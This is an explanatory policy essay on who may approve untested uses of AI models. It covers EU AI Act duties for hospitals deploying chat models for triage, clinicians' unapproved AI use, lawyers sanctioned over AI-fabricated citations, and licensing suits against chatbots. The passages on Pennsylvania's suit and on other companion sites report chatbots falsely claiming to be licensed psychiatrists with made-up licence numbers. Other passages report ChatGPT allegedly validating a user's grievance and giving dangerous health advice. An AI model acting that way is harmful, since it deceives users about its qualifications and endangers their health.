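Developers earn money when people use their models, which is a good reason to be wary of the permissions they grant. Requiring a professional to review the output costs the developer almost nothing and lets it make the sale.

The same interest makes a refusal more credible, because the company gives up revenue by refusing. Anthropic put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk, which is decent evidence of sincerity. However, a reputation for caution may attract other customers, and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity. Motives also matter less when outsiders can check the reasons. If Anthropic published its tests of Claude on target identification, readers wouldn't have to trust the company's intentions.

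### No public mandate

A serious objection to a company setting rules for an army is that nobody elected it. President Trump made this point about Anthropic in his order, writing that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The usual reply is that a private seller may set its own limits unless the public's representatives change the law. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, goes further and argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices, including its safeguards. On that view, a developer needs no mandate to decide what its model will refuse, just as a publisher needs none to turn down a manuscript. The comparison is weaker when a customer depends on the model to act as well as produce text.

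The government's reply to Anthropic also doesn't apply to most deployers. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Department because the president and the secretary are responsible for national defense. A hospital has no comparable public authority over its patients. If a developer banned the use of its model for triage, the hospital could find another supplier or argue that the ban was mistaken, but it could not claim a constitutional role in choosing among lawful uses.

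## What does a deployer take on when it gives a model a new purpose?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets duties according to risk. Under the Act, a hospital that uses a general chat model to rank its emergency patients can legally become the maker of a new high-risk system, with most of the duties of a company that sells one. By contrast, when an American doctor prescribes an epilepsy drug for back pain, the law still treats her as a doctor and the company as the drug's maker.

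### Whose purpose counts

The Act divides most duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority outside private life. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a hospital that buys it for its staff is a deployer. One organization can be both (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*).

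A system's intended purpose largely decides whether it is "high-risk", the Act's strictest category of permitted systems. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published for comment in May, distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it.

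The definition on its own makes the hospital's plans irrelevant, because the provider sets the purpose. Article 25 covers customers who plan a different use.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk. Using a chat model to rank emergency patients would fall under the rule on changed purpose.

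A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act without changing the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general chat system and sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist. Because recruitment is a high-risk area, the company becomes the system's provider. The paper was written for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

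Schnurr imagines personnel staff who rank candidates by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills. It isn't clear whether this counts as a new purpose. A hospital's use could shift gradually in the same way. A nurse might ask the chat model to shorten one patient's notes, then to compare two patients, and some weeks later to say who should go first. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

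AI agents make the rule even harder to apply. Schnurr points out that an agent connected to an organization's systems might start a high-risk task that nobody gave it, while Article 25 is written for cases where somebody changed the purpose.

A hospital might also become a provider even if Article 25 doesn't apply. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. If the hospital's IT department connects a model to patient records, writes the instructions and names the result, it has arguably developed an AI system, as a software company would.

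### What the developer must hand over

Once the hospital becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, though it remains responsible for its own product elsewhere. It must still cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for example for testing. It may protect its trade secrets.

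A developer that has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one doesn't owe the new provider the cooperation or the documents. A hospital that ignores such a ban therefore takes on all of the duties without this help. This exception is fair to the developer, which shouldn't have to support a project it has refused. It is less fair to the patients, because the developer may well have banned the use after seeing the model fail at it. A narrower exception could have kept the duty to disclose known failures and dropped the rest.

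The hospital can get information in two other ways. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model inside it, covering the necessary information, technical access and assistance. This requirement has no exception for developers that have banned the use, but such a developer can decline to sign. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. It applies whether or not the eventual use is high-risk, although models released under open licenses are mostly exempt. The information is about the model in general, so it may not mention triage.

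### Retraining the model

The Act treats the model separately from the system built around it, and a hospital that retrains a model might become the provider of the model too. The Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. Not every modification counts. The modifier becomes the provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing effort, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025):

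compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train the original model. The modifier then uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

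A hospital would be very unlikely to reach either compute threshold. If it retrained a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 triage notes of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, in three passes, it would use about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/2,000 of the lower threshold. A company that did reach a threshold would have to document only its own modification, unless the model carried systemic risk, in which case the company would take on all the obligations for such models.

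The compute test makes sense for deciding who should document a model, but it is a poor measure of danger. A one-page prompt can turn a chat model into a triage tool without any training, and a little retraining can remove a model's refusals. The high-risk rules still cover the triage tool because they depend on its purpose.

### Emergency triage in Annex III

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Point 5(d) covers sorting emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's example is a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft the same way, although the clumsy wording could be read as covering only the dispatching of triage systems.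 Software that schedules ordinary appointments or estimates healing times for bed management is outside the category.

The hospital would still take on these obligations if it left the final decision to a nurse. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The American exemption for decision support gives more weight to human review.

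Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The Commission's example is a system that shows rescuers where casualties are and how warm their bodies are, without judging who needs help first. A screen listing each waiting patient's pulse and arrival time might also qualify, but probably not if the software ranks the patients. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring patients on their health data probably counts as profiling.

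### The duties

Article 16 makes a provider responsible for meeting the Act's technical requirements and for putting its name on the system, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces it. Together with the articles around it, it would give the hospital these duties:

| Duty as provider | What it would involve for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the tool's life | Work out how a wrong ranking could hurt a patient, and reduce the chance of it |
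| Control the quality of training and test data | Choose test cases that resemble the hospital's patients, including children and people who speak little of the local language |
| Keep technical documents and automatic logs | Record the model version, the prompt and each ranking |
| Write instructions and design for human oversight | Let nurses understand, overrule and switch off the tool |
| Ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and security | Measure how often the tool ranks a critically ill patient too low |
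| Run a quality management system | Decide who approves a change, such as a new model version |
| Assess conformity, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool | Check the tool against the Act before using it |
| Monitor the tool and report serious incidents | Tell the authorities if a ranking contributes to a death or serious injury |

For this part of Annex III, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The hospital can therefore approve its own use without an outside body examining its evidence beforehand, and the Act relies on records and later inspection to check compliance. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) puts the highest fines, which are for banned practices, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Breaches of a provider's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

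The hospital would also remain a deployer. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists the main duties under Article 26: following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system and supporting them, keeping input data suitable, monitoring the system, and suspending it if a risk appears. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them.

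Hospitals that provide public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. The assessment describes who may be affected, what could go wrong and how people can complain, and the hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission is taking comments on a template until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These duties to regulators, staff and patients all apply before any harm occurs. Whether an injured patient can claim compensation depends on other law, including the EU Product Liability Directive.

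### Changed and home-made medical devices

Similarly, under Article 16 of the EU's medical device regulation (2017/745), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that adopted an insulin app certified for adults as its standard tool for teenagers would risk taking on those obligations. The article does not define when a series of individual off-label decisions becomes a change of purpose.

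Article 16 fits the triage tool badly, because a chat model sold for general purposes isn't a device on the market. A hospital that writes a medical purpose into the prompt looks more like somebody making a new device. Article 5(5) of the same regulation lets health institutions make devices for their own patients without most of the usual requirements, on several conditions:

- The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements.
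- The hospital must make and use it under a quality management system, and may not transfer it to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.
- The hospital must justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It must publish a declaration about the device, review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

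The condition about the market could be decisive. If a company sells a certified triage tool that works well enough, the hospital can't justify making its own just because a general chat model is cheaper. The American policy on devices that practitioners make for their own use has no such condition.

The European Commission explains that a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act as a regulated product only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A company selling triage software would usually need such an assessment, but a hospital using the in-house rule would not. Under the Commission's draft, a triage system that isn't high-risk as a regulated product is still high-risk under Annex III. Another paragraph mentions only triage systems that are not medical devices, so it isn't entirely clear whether Annex III covers the hospital's system. On the more natural reading it does,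 and the hospital avoids the outside assessment but still has the rest of the AI Act's duties.

### What applies now

Most of the AI Act's duties for the triage tool are not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This set of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates for deployers, which should also apply to Article 25 because it is in the same section of the Act.

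The legislators' reasons, given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), were that technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare, which had made compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

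Some rules already apply. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties of general-purpose model developers in August 2025. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026. Deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Medical device law has applied since 2021 and is the main legal constraint on a European hospital that starts using a chat model to rank patients today.

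A hospital also has a reason to start using a system early, because the Act exempts most systems already in service when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### When the developer never ruled out the use

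Article 25 shifts the duties to the hospital only if the general system was not already high-risk, so a lot depends on how to classify ChatGPT or Copilot before the hospital does anything with it.

Under the European Commission's draft, a general system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. On this reading, a developer that never mentions triage may already be the provider of a high-risk triage system. It would be responsible for risk management, conformity assessment and monitoring, and the hospital using the system would have only a deployer's duties.

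The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user, not the general-purpose provider, defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose tool, because the user determines what the tool is for in each case. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention, unless the user has first become the provider under Article 25.

The Commission's position has a practical advantage because, without legal duties for uses it didn't mention, a developer could advertise a model for every kind of work and leave each customer to deal with the law. The developer can also run some tests once that thousands of hospitals would otherwise repeat. But the definition covers the use "as specified" in the provider's materials, and it is hard to argue that a company specified a use it never mentioned. The draft is more convincing about a company that promotes a use but forbids it in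 the small print.

The high-risk uses in Annex III range from exam marking to border control, and no developer can assess a chat model for all of them. Developers may therefore exclude the whole list, which the Commission doesn't want. Each hospital that used the model for one of them anyway would then become the provider, and the exception in Article 25 would release the developer from its duty to help the hospital.

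Anthropic allows triage if a qualified person reviews the result. The draft names usage policies among the documents that reveal a system's purpose, and conditional permission looks much like an intended use. Banning triage in Europe would therefore be safer for Anthropic than keeping its present conditions, even though they are sensible.

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

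### Can a small hospital test a model it did not build?

The strongest practical objection to giving deployers these duties is that many of them can't carry them out. A hospital with two triage nurses and no data scientist, for example, has never seen the training data and can't examine the model's workings. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

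Faults can also arise from how systems interact. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores surgical patients' risk and another uses the score to set alarm levels on the ward. An update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Even a large hospital could easily miss this, and a small one probably would.

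The hospital chose the use and sees the cases, and much of the necessary testing doesn't require access to the model's workings. Penda Health did such testing on a model it had not built. A small hospital could run 300 past cases through its tool and have an experienced nurse look for patients ranked dangerously low. If she found none, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 1%. A hospital of any size that can't do this much testing has little basis for exposing its patients to the tool.

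This answers the objection for common errors but not for rare ones or for errors that affect a minority. If one patient in twenty speaks little of the local language, the 300 cases will include about 15 such patients. Finding no errors in 15 cases could still occur with an error rate of nearly one in five. Hospitals could pool their cases to get a larger sample, or buy a finished product from a company that accepts the provider's role. A hospital that bought one would be less free to choose its own uses, since changing the product's purpose might make the hospital the provider again.

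The hospital also has a conflict of interest, because it saves staff time if the tool works, while its patients bear most of the harm if it doesn't. Developers have conflicts of interest too, but the hospital both writes the safety assessment for its tool and approves it. The rights assessment describes the patients' interests, and an authority receives the results, but patients have no vote on whether the hospital uses the tool.

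Heavy duties on deployers may also lead staff to use models unofficially. If a hospital gives up on an official triage tool because of the paperwork, its nurses may still paste notes into a chat model on a busy night. Nobody would have tested that use, and if a patient came to harm, the hospital would have no log of how the model ranked patients.

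## When may the person using the model decide alone?

A nurse who pastes patients' notes into a chat model has approved an untested use by herself, and so has a person at home who asks the same model about her own rash. The nurse works under a license and for an employer, and her patients bear the consequences of a mistake, whereas the person at home acts only for herself and bears the consequences herself.

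### Clinicians who bring their own tools

Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed staff and students at a medical school and hospital in Tucson, Arizona, about AI tools that the institution did not provide, manage or govern. They emailed about 2,000 people once, in May 2026, and 44 completed the survey.

Of those 44, 43 had used AI for work in the previous six months, even without counting the one tool the institution provided, a program for writing clinical notes. Twenty-eight had used chat models such as ChatGPT, and 28 had used decision support or diagnostic tools such as OpenEvidence. More than 60% used AI for emails, letters and reports. Clinicians who spent more of their time on patient care also often used it for help with diagnosis and clinical decisions.

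With a response rate of 2.2%, the survey can't show how common the practice is. The true share could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the people who ignored the email used such tools. The survey does show that some clinicians use unapproved tools for diagnosis, and emergency medicine was one of the two best-represented departments. It did not ask what patient information they typed in or how they checked the answers.

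A much larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,692 doctors in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 72% used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association reported 81% in its press release, but that includes the 9% who weren't sure what AI their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Use for help with diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%.

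The association did not separately count doctors who used tools their employer hadn't supplied, but it found that 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using such tools, compared with 42% for tools from their own institution. Most doctors also want a say in adopting AI, with 55% wanting their practice to consult them and another 30% wanting to be responsible for it. But 27% had no AI training, and only 11% of those with training had received a lot.

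### What lawyers must know about their tools

Lawyers have more explicit guidance. In July 2024 the American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct, which the states adapt, to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The duty of competence requires a lawyer to bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. Under the opinion, she can use an AI tool without anyone approving it first and doesn't have to become an expert in AI, but she must have a reasonable understanding of what that particular tool can and can't do.

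How much of the output a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one example from the opinion, a lawyer wants summaries of many long contracts. She can first read a smaller set herself and compare them with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest. This is local validation by a single professional, and it can miss rare mistakes, as Penda's audit of 100 cases can.

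The opinion is stricter about confidentiality. A lawyer's license does not let her decide alone to enter confidential information into a tool that learns from what people type. She needs the client's informed consent first, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion is only advisory, and state courts and bar authorities enforce their own rules.

Courts tend to punish lawyers for what they file and how they explain it, and pay less attention to how they chose the tool. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, for briefs that cited nonexistent cases and misrepresented real ones. The court thought it probable that unlicensed brief writers had used generative AI without authorization, and found that the lawyers had failed to verify the filings,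 according to the AI Incident Database (2026). It fined each lawyer $2,500 and barred both from practising before it for six months. ArcaMax reports that the court disciplined them for the errors and for their lack of candour about the cause, not simply for using AI.

Sethi then had to defend himself before the Board of Immigration Appeals. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), he argued that requirements to disclose or verify AI use would deal with the risk. The board rejected this argument and suspended him for the same six months.

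Leaving the choice of tool to lawyers works fairly well because other people check the result. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who cited four cases that did not exist. Her opponent, the city, noticed within about two weeks, and the judge demanded copies, which she did not provide. Ohio's supreme court suspended her indefinitely in November, partly for neglecting other clients. A patient has no opponent who looks up the doctor's sources, and a model's bad suggestion may look like an ordinary misjudgment or bad luck.

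### Does a license cover the choice of tool?

Doctors already consult textbooks, colleagues and search engines without asking permission, and they can use a chat model in much the same way. If a dermatologist asks a model for possible causes of a rash she has just examined, she has the training to reject most bad suggestions before they affect the patient.

A medical license protects the patient much less when the doctor can't check the model's answer. If a dermatologist asks a model to interpret a heart trace, she may have little besides its answer to go on. Her license is still valid, because American medical licenses are not divided by specialty, and in principle a psychiatrist may operate on a heart. Hospitals prevent this by granting each doctor "privileges" for particular procedures, and they could require similar permission for unfamiliar AI tools.

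Like the triage nurse, a professional working alone is also unlikely to notice a small bias that shows up only across many cases. A doctor also doesn't have sole authority to share a patient's information. American privacy law generally requires a hospital to have a contract with an outside company before that company handles identifiable records for it, and a doctor's personal chat account usually isn't covered by one.

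For these reasons, a license seems to cover little more than tools whose answers the professional can check herself, in the time she has, without exposing the patient's records. The triage nurse could ask a chat model whether two drugs interact and then check the answer in a reference work. But she couldn't reasonably decide on her own to let it set the order of the queue, because the order affects every patient in the room, including those under other nurses' care.

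Whether the doctor should tell patients is harder to settle. When the American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear liability rules came first, and requirements for patient consent and disclosure came last. The survey measured doctors' trust, so it is weak evidence of what patients are owed. If a doctor confirms the model's suggestion in a reference work, she probably has no more need to disclose the suggestion than the reference work. If she relies on an answer she can't confirm, she ought to tell the patient, who is taking a risk she hasn't assessed.

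### Risks to oneself and to other people

Members of the public owe no professional duty when they use a model for themselves. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for her own good. One lawsuit against OpenAI concerns alleged harm to the user, and another concerns alleged harm to someone else.

According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. If this is true, he both took the risk and was injured by it.

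In the other case, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer told her that the settlement ruled this out. Nippon Life, the insurer, alleges that she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and that ChatGPT agreed she had (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). It also alleges that she fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings allegedly included a fabricated citation and unsupported accusations against one of the insurer's lawyers. Nippon Life bore much of the cost of her choice, though it had never agreed to it.

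Medical choices can affect other people too. Someone who takes leftover antibiotics on a model's advice may help resistant bacteria spread, and a parent who asks about a child's fever is taking a risk for someone who can't consent. Most questions people ask about their own health are far less serious.

### The argument for self-medication

In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, makes the most developed case for letting patients take medical risks without permission. She starts from informed consent, which bars doctors from treating a competent adult who refuses, even if they think the refusal is foolish. In a lecture that Duke University summarized under the same title (2017), she builds on this by arguing that if patients may refuse treatment against a doctor's advice, they should also be free to take a risky treatment against that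 advice.

Flanigan has two reasons for trusting patients. First, people have a right to make decisions about their own bodies. Second, patients differ in what they care about and how much risk they will accept, and she writes in an excerpt in the University of Richmond's *Op-ed by Jess Flanigan considers libertarianism and medicine (The Washington Post)* (2017) that people generally judge their overall interests better than a physician or official would. She therefore objects both to prescription requirements and to the FDA's power to keep drugs from adults who want them. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, a review of her book, Anomaly calls it a "jarring fact" that people in many countries must ask a doctor's permission to get most medications. Under Flanigan's scheme, anyone who preferred to consult a doctor or take only government-certified drugs could still do so.

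Critics have attacked both the step from a right to refuse treatment to a right to obtain it and the claim about knowledge. *On Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2022) argues that a person can coherently accept informed consent and still deny a right to self-medicate. For example, one might see consent as protecting people from interference with their bodies. That protection would let a patient refuse surgery but would not entitle her to be supplied with a drug. Flanigan could reply that a prescription rule does interfere, because it stops a willing pharmacist from selling.

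The claim about knowledge is more vulnerable. Flanigan wants the constitution to protect the right to self-medicate, and *Is Visiting the Pharmacy Like Voting at the Poll?* (2022) objects that her argument for this protection assumes people judge poorly when they vote, while the argument about knowledge assumes they judge well when they buy medicine. A defender might reply that a patient has every reason to study her own illness, while voters have little reason to study the issues because one vote rarely changes anything, but wanting to know something doesn't make a person able to find it out. *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate* (Roberts 2020) examines how safeguards could protect people from their own ignorance if they had such a right.

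Using a chat model for oneself is easier to defend than taking an unapproved drug, because an answer has no effect until someone acts on it. If Flanigan is right that people may choose to take unapproved drugs, they may also choose to ask a model their own questions. But both choices are open to the same objection, that people may not know the risks they are taking. A woman with a headache knows better than anyone how much she would mind a night in the emergency department, but she doesn't know how often the model mistakes a brain haemorrhage for a migraine. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions from the model's answers.

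### The Right to Try Act

American law gives patients some of the authority Flanigan wants, under narrow conditions. The federal Right to Try Act, signed in May 2018, lets patients take drugs that the FDA has not approved for any use if they have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify this and may not take payment from the manufacturer for doing so. The patient must also give written informed consent.

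The drug must also have completed a phase 1 trial, which usually tests safety and dosage in a small group of people, and its maker must still be developing it. The maker can refuse to supply it.

Before the Right to Try Act, seriously ill patients could get unapproved drugs through the FDA's expanded access program, and the agency grants nearly all requests. The Act removes the need for FDA permission and ethics board review. It also largely shields doctors and manufacturers from lawsuits. Supporters say it ends a pointless delay for dying people. Opponents point out that the delay was short and that the FDA sometimes adjusted the dose or the safety monitoring before it agreed.

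Even this law doesn't let the patient decide alone, since a doctor and a manufacturer must both agree. The phase 1 requirement means somebody has at least begun to measure the risk, though only roughly. If none of 30 volunteers dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

No law requires anything like a phase 1 trial before a person asks a chat model about chest pain, and no doctor certifies that she has run out of better options. She usually has better options, such as calling a doctor. But most questions to a model are far less dangerous than an experimental drug, and requiring a doctor's certificate for each one would be unreasonable.

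### Consent to a risk that nobody has measured

In ordinary care, informed consent requires the doctor to explain the treatment, its likely benefits and risks, and the alternatives. When nobody has measured the risks, the doctor can describe the treatment and the alternatives, but not how likely harm is. People can still give informed consent, as volunteers in first-in-human trials do when they accept unknown risks. In those trials, an ethics board reviews the plan beforehand and staff watch the volunteers for harm.

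*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a chat model's users could be told at present. It includes 24 studies of models that inform patients about long-term conditions outside clinical care. All 24 assessed the quality of the answers, and 13 relied on small expert panels, typically of two to five people. The models did well on general topics and worse on specialised ones, and often gave unreliable citations. A patient can't learn from such ratings how often people who follow the advice come to harm.

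An honest disclosure could still tell her that nobody has tested this use, what the closest evidence is and how her case differs from it, how bad a wrong answer could be, and what she could do instead. It should also name the signs that she should stop relying on the model and get help. Her consent would be worthless if she mistook an unknown risk for a small one. A fluent, confident answer makes that mistake easy, and a disclaimer in the terms of use that the product does not give medical advice doesn't correct it.

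The timing of a warning matters as much as its content. A notice that a person accepts when she opens an account can't warn her about a question she will ask six months later. The model's answer is the natural place for the warning, and only the company that runs the model can put it there. The company would have to use warnings selectively, because people will soon ignore one that accompanies every answer about a cough. She needs almost no disclosure when she asks which moisturiser to buy, but a good deal if the answer might persuade her to stay at home with chest pain. In that case, advice to call an ambulance would help her more than any account of the uncertainty.

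### Laws against practising without a license

States have long made it illegal to practise medicine or law without a license, and some now apply those laws to chatbots. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create and talk to invented characters. The state relied on its decades-old Medical Practice Act rather than a new AI statute, as Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* explains.

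The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." People had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, the character said yes and gave a false license number.

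Under the Act, it is illegal for anyone without a license to practise medicine or claim to be authorized to practise it. The second violation is easier to prove here, because Emilie's claim is in the transcript. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. It wants a court order to stop the company, the only defendant. The investigator broke no law by asking, and neither did the thousands of people who had talked to Emilie before him.

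*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five sites besides Character.AI, including Replika and Nomi.AI, gave a journalist false Pennsylvania license numbers. Where a site had no ready-made doctor, the journalist created one by typing in a description. Users who have just invented a doctor can hardly believe that the doctor is real, so the case for protecting them is weaker than the case for protecting users who find a character somebody else made, as the investigator did.

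Companies may argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech, but a recent ruling on human doctors gives the states some support. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a local license to consult with patients there by telemedicine. The court found that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. It is still unclear whether that tradition covers a conversation with an invented character.

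Some states have written new laws for AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Nevada's 2025 law prohibits companies from claiming that their AI systems can provide mental health care. Illinois's 2025 law goes further and prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

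The Illinois law also limits professionals. A therapist may use AI for scheduling and, with the client's written consent, for certain records of sessions. She may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, or adopt its treatment plans without reviewing and approving them. Her license therefore doesn't let her decide alone on every use of AI. But the law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and a person in Illinois can still tell a general chat model that she feels low.

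### Chatbots and the practice of law

As of October 2026, the federal court in Chicago hearing the Nippon Life case had not decided whether a chatbot can engage in the unlicensed practice of law. People may represent themselves without a license, so Dela Torre did not break the licensing rule by writing her own filings. According to Kalish, an unlicensed friend who had given her the same help would clearly have broken it. The dispute is about whether OpenAI is in the friend's position.

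OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that complaints should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tool. Nippon sued under a law from the 1800s that was written for unlicensed individuals. It did not rely on a 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services and looks like a closer fit, so a ruling against Nippon might not settle much.

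Nippon is an awkward plaintiff because these laws are meant to protect the person being represented, who here is its opponent, Dela Torre. In an 1841 case, the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the licensing requirement protects that person from the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". States also did not have to impose this restriction. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana extended it to every voter in 1851.

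If courts or legislatures hold companies to these laws, people will still be free to ask legal and medical questions, but they may not get answers. The cheapest way for a company to comply is to have its model refuse such questions, and the company would lose little. People who can't afford a professional would lose the most. Two studies cited by Kalish detected AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Some of those filings probably resemble Dela Torre's, but in other cases AI may have been the only competent help the person had. Banning models from claiming to be lawyers or doctors would stop the deception while leaving most of that help available.

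## Who should answer for harm from an untested use?

Suppose the hospital's chat model puts a man with internal bleeding ninth in the queue, and he dies before a doctor sees him. His family could sue the nurse, the hospital or the developer, and would have to prove different things against each.

### Negligence and malpractice

In a negligence claim, the family must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, failed in it, and so caused his death. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the tugboat case mentioned earlier, later gave a formula for the second of these steps, in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when

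B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss.

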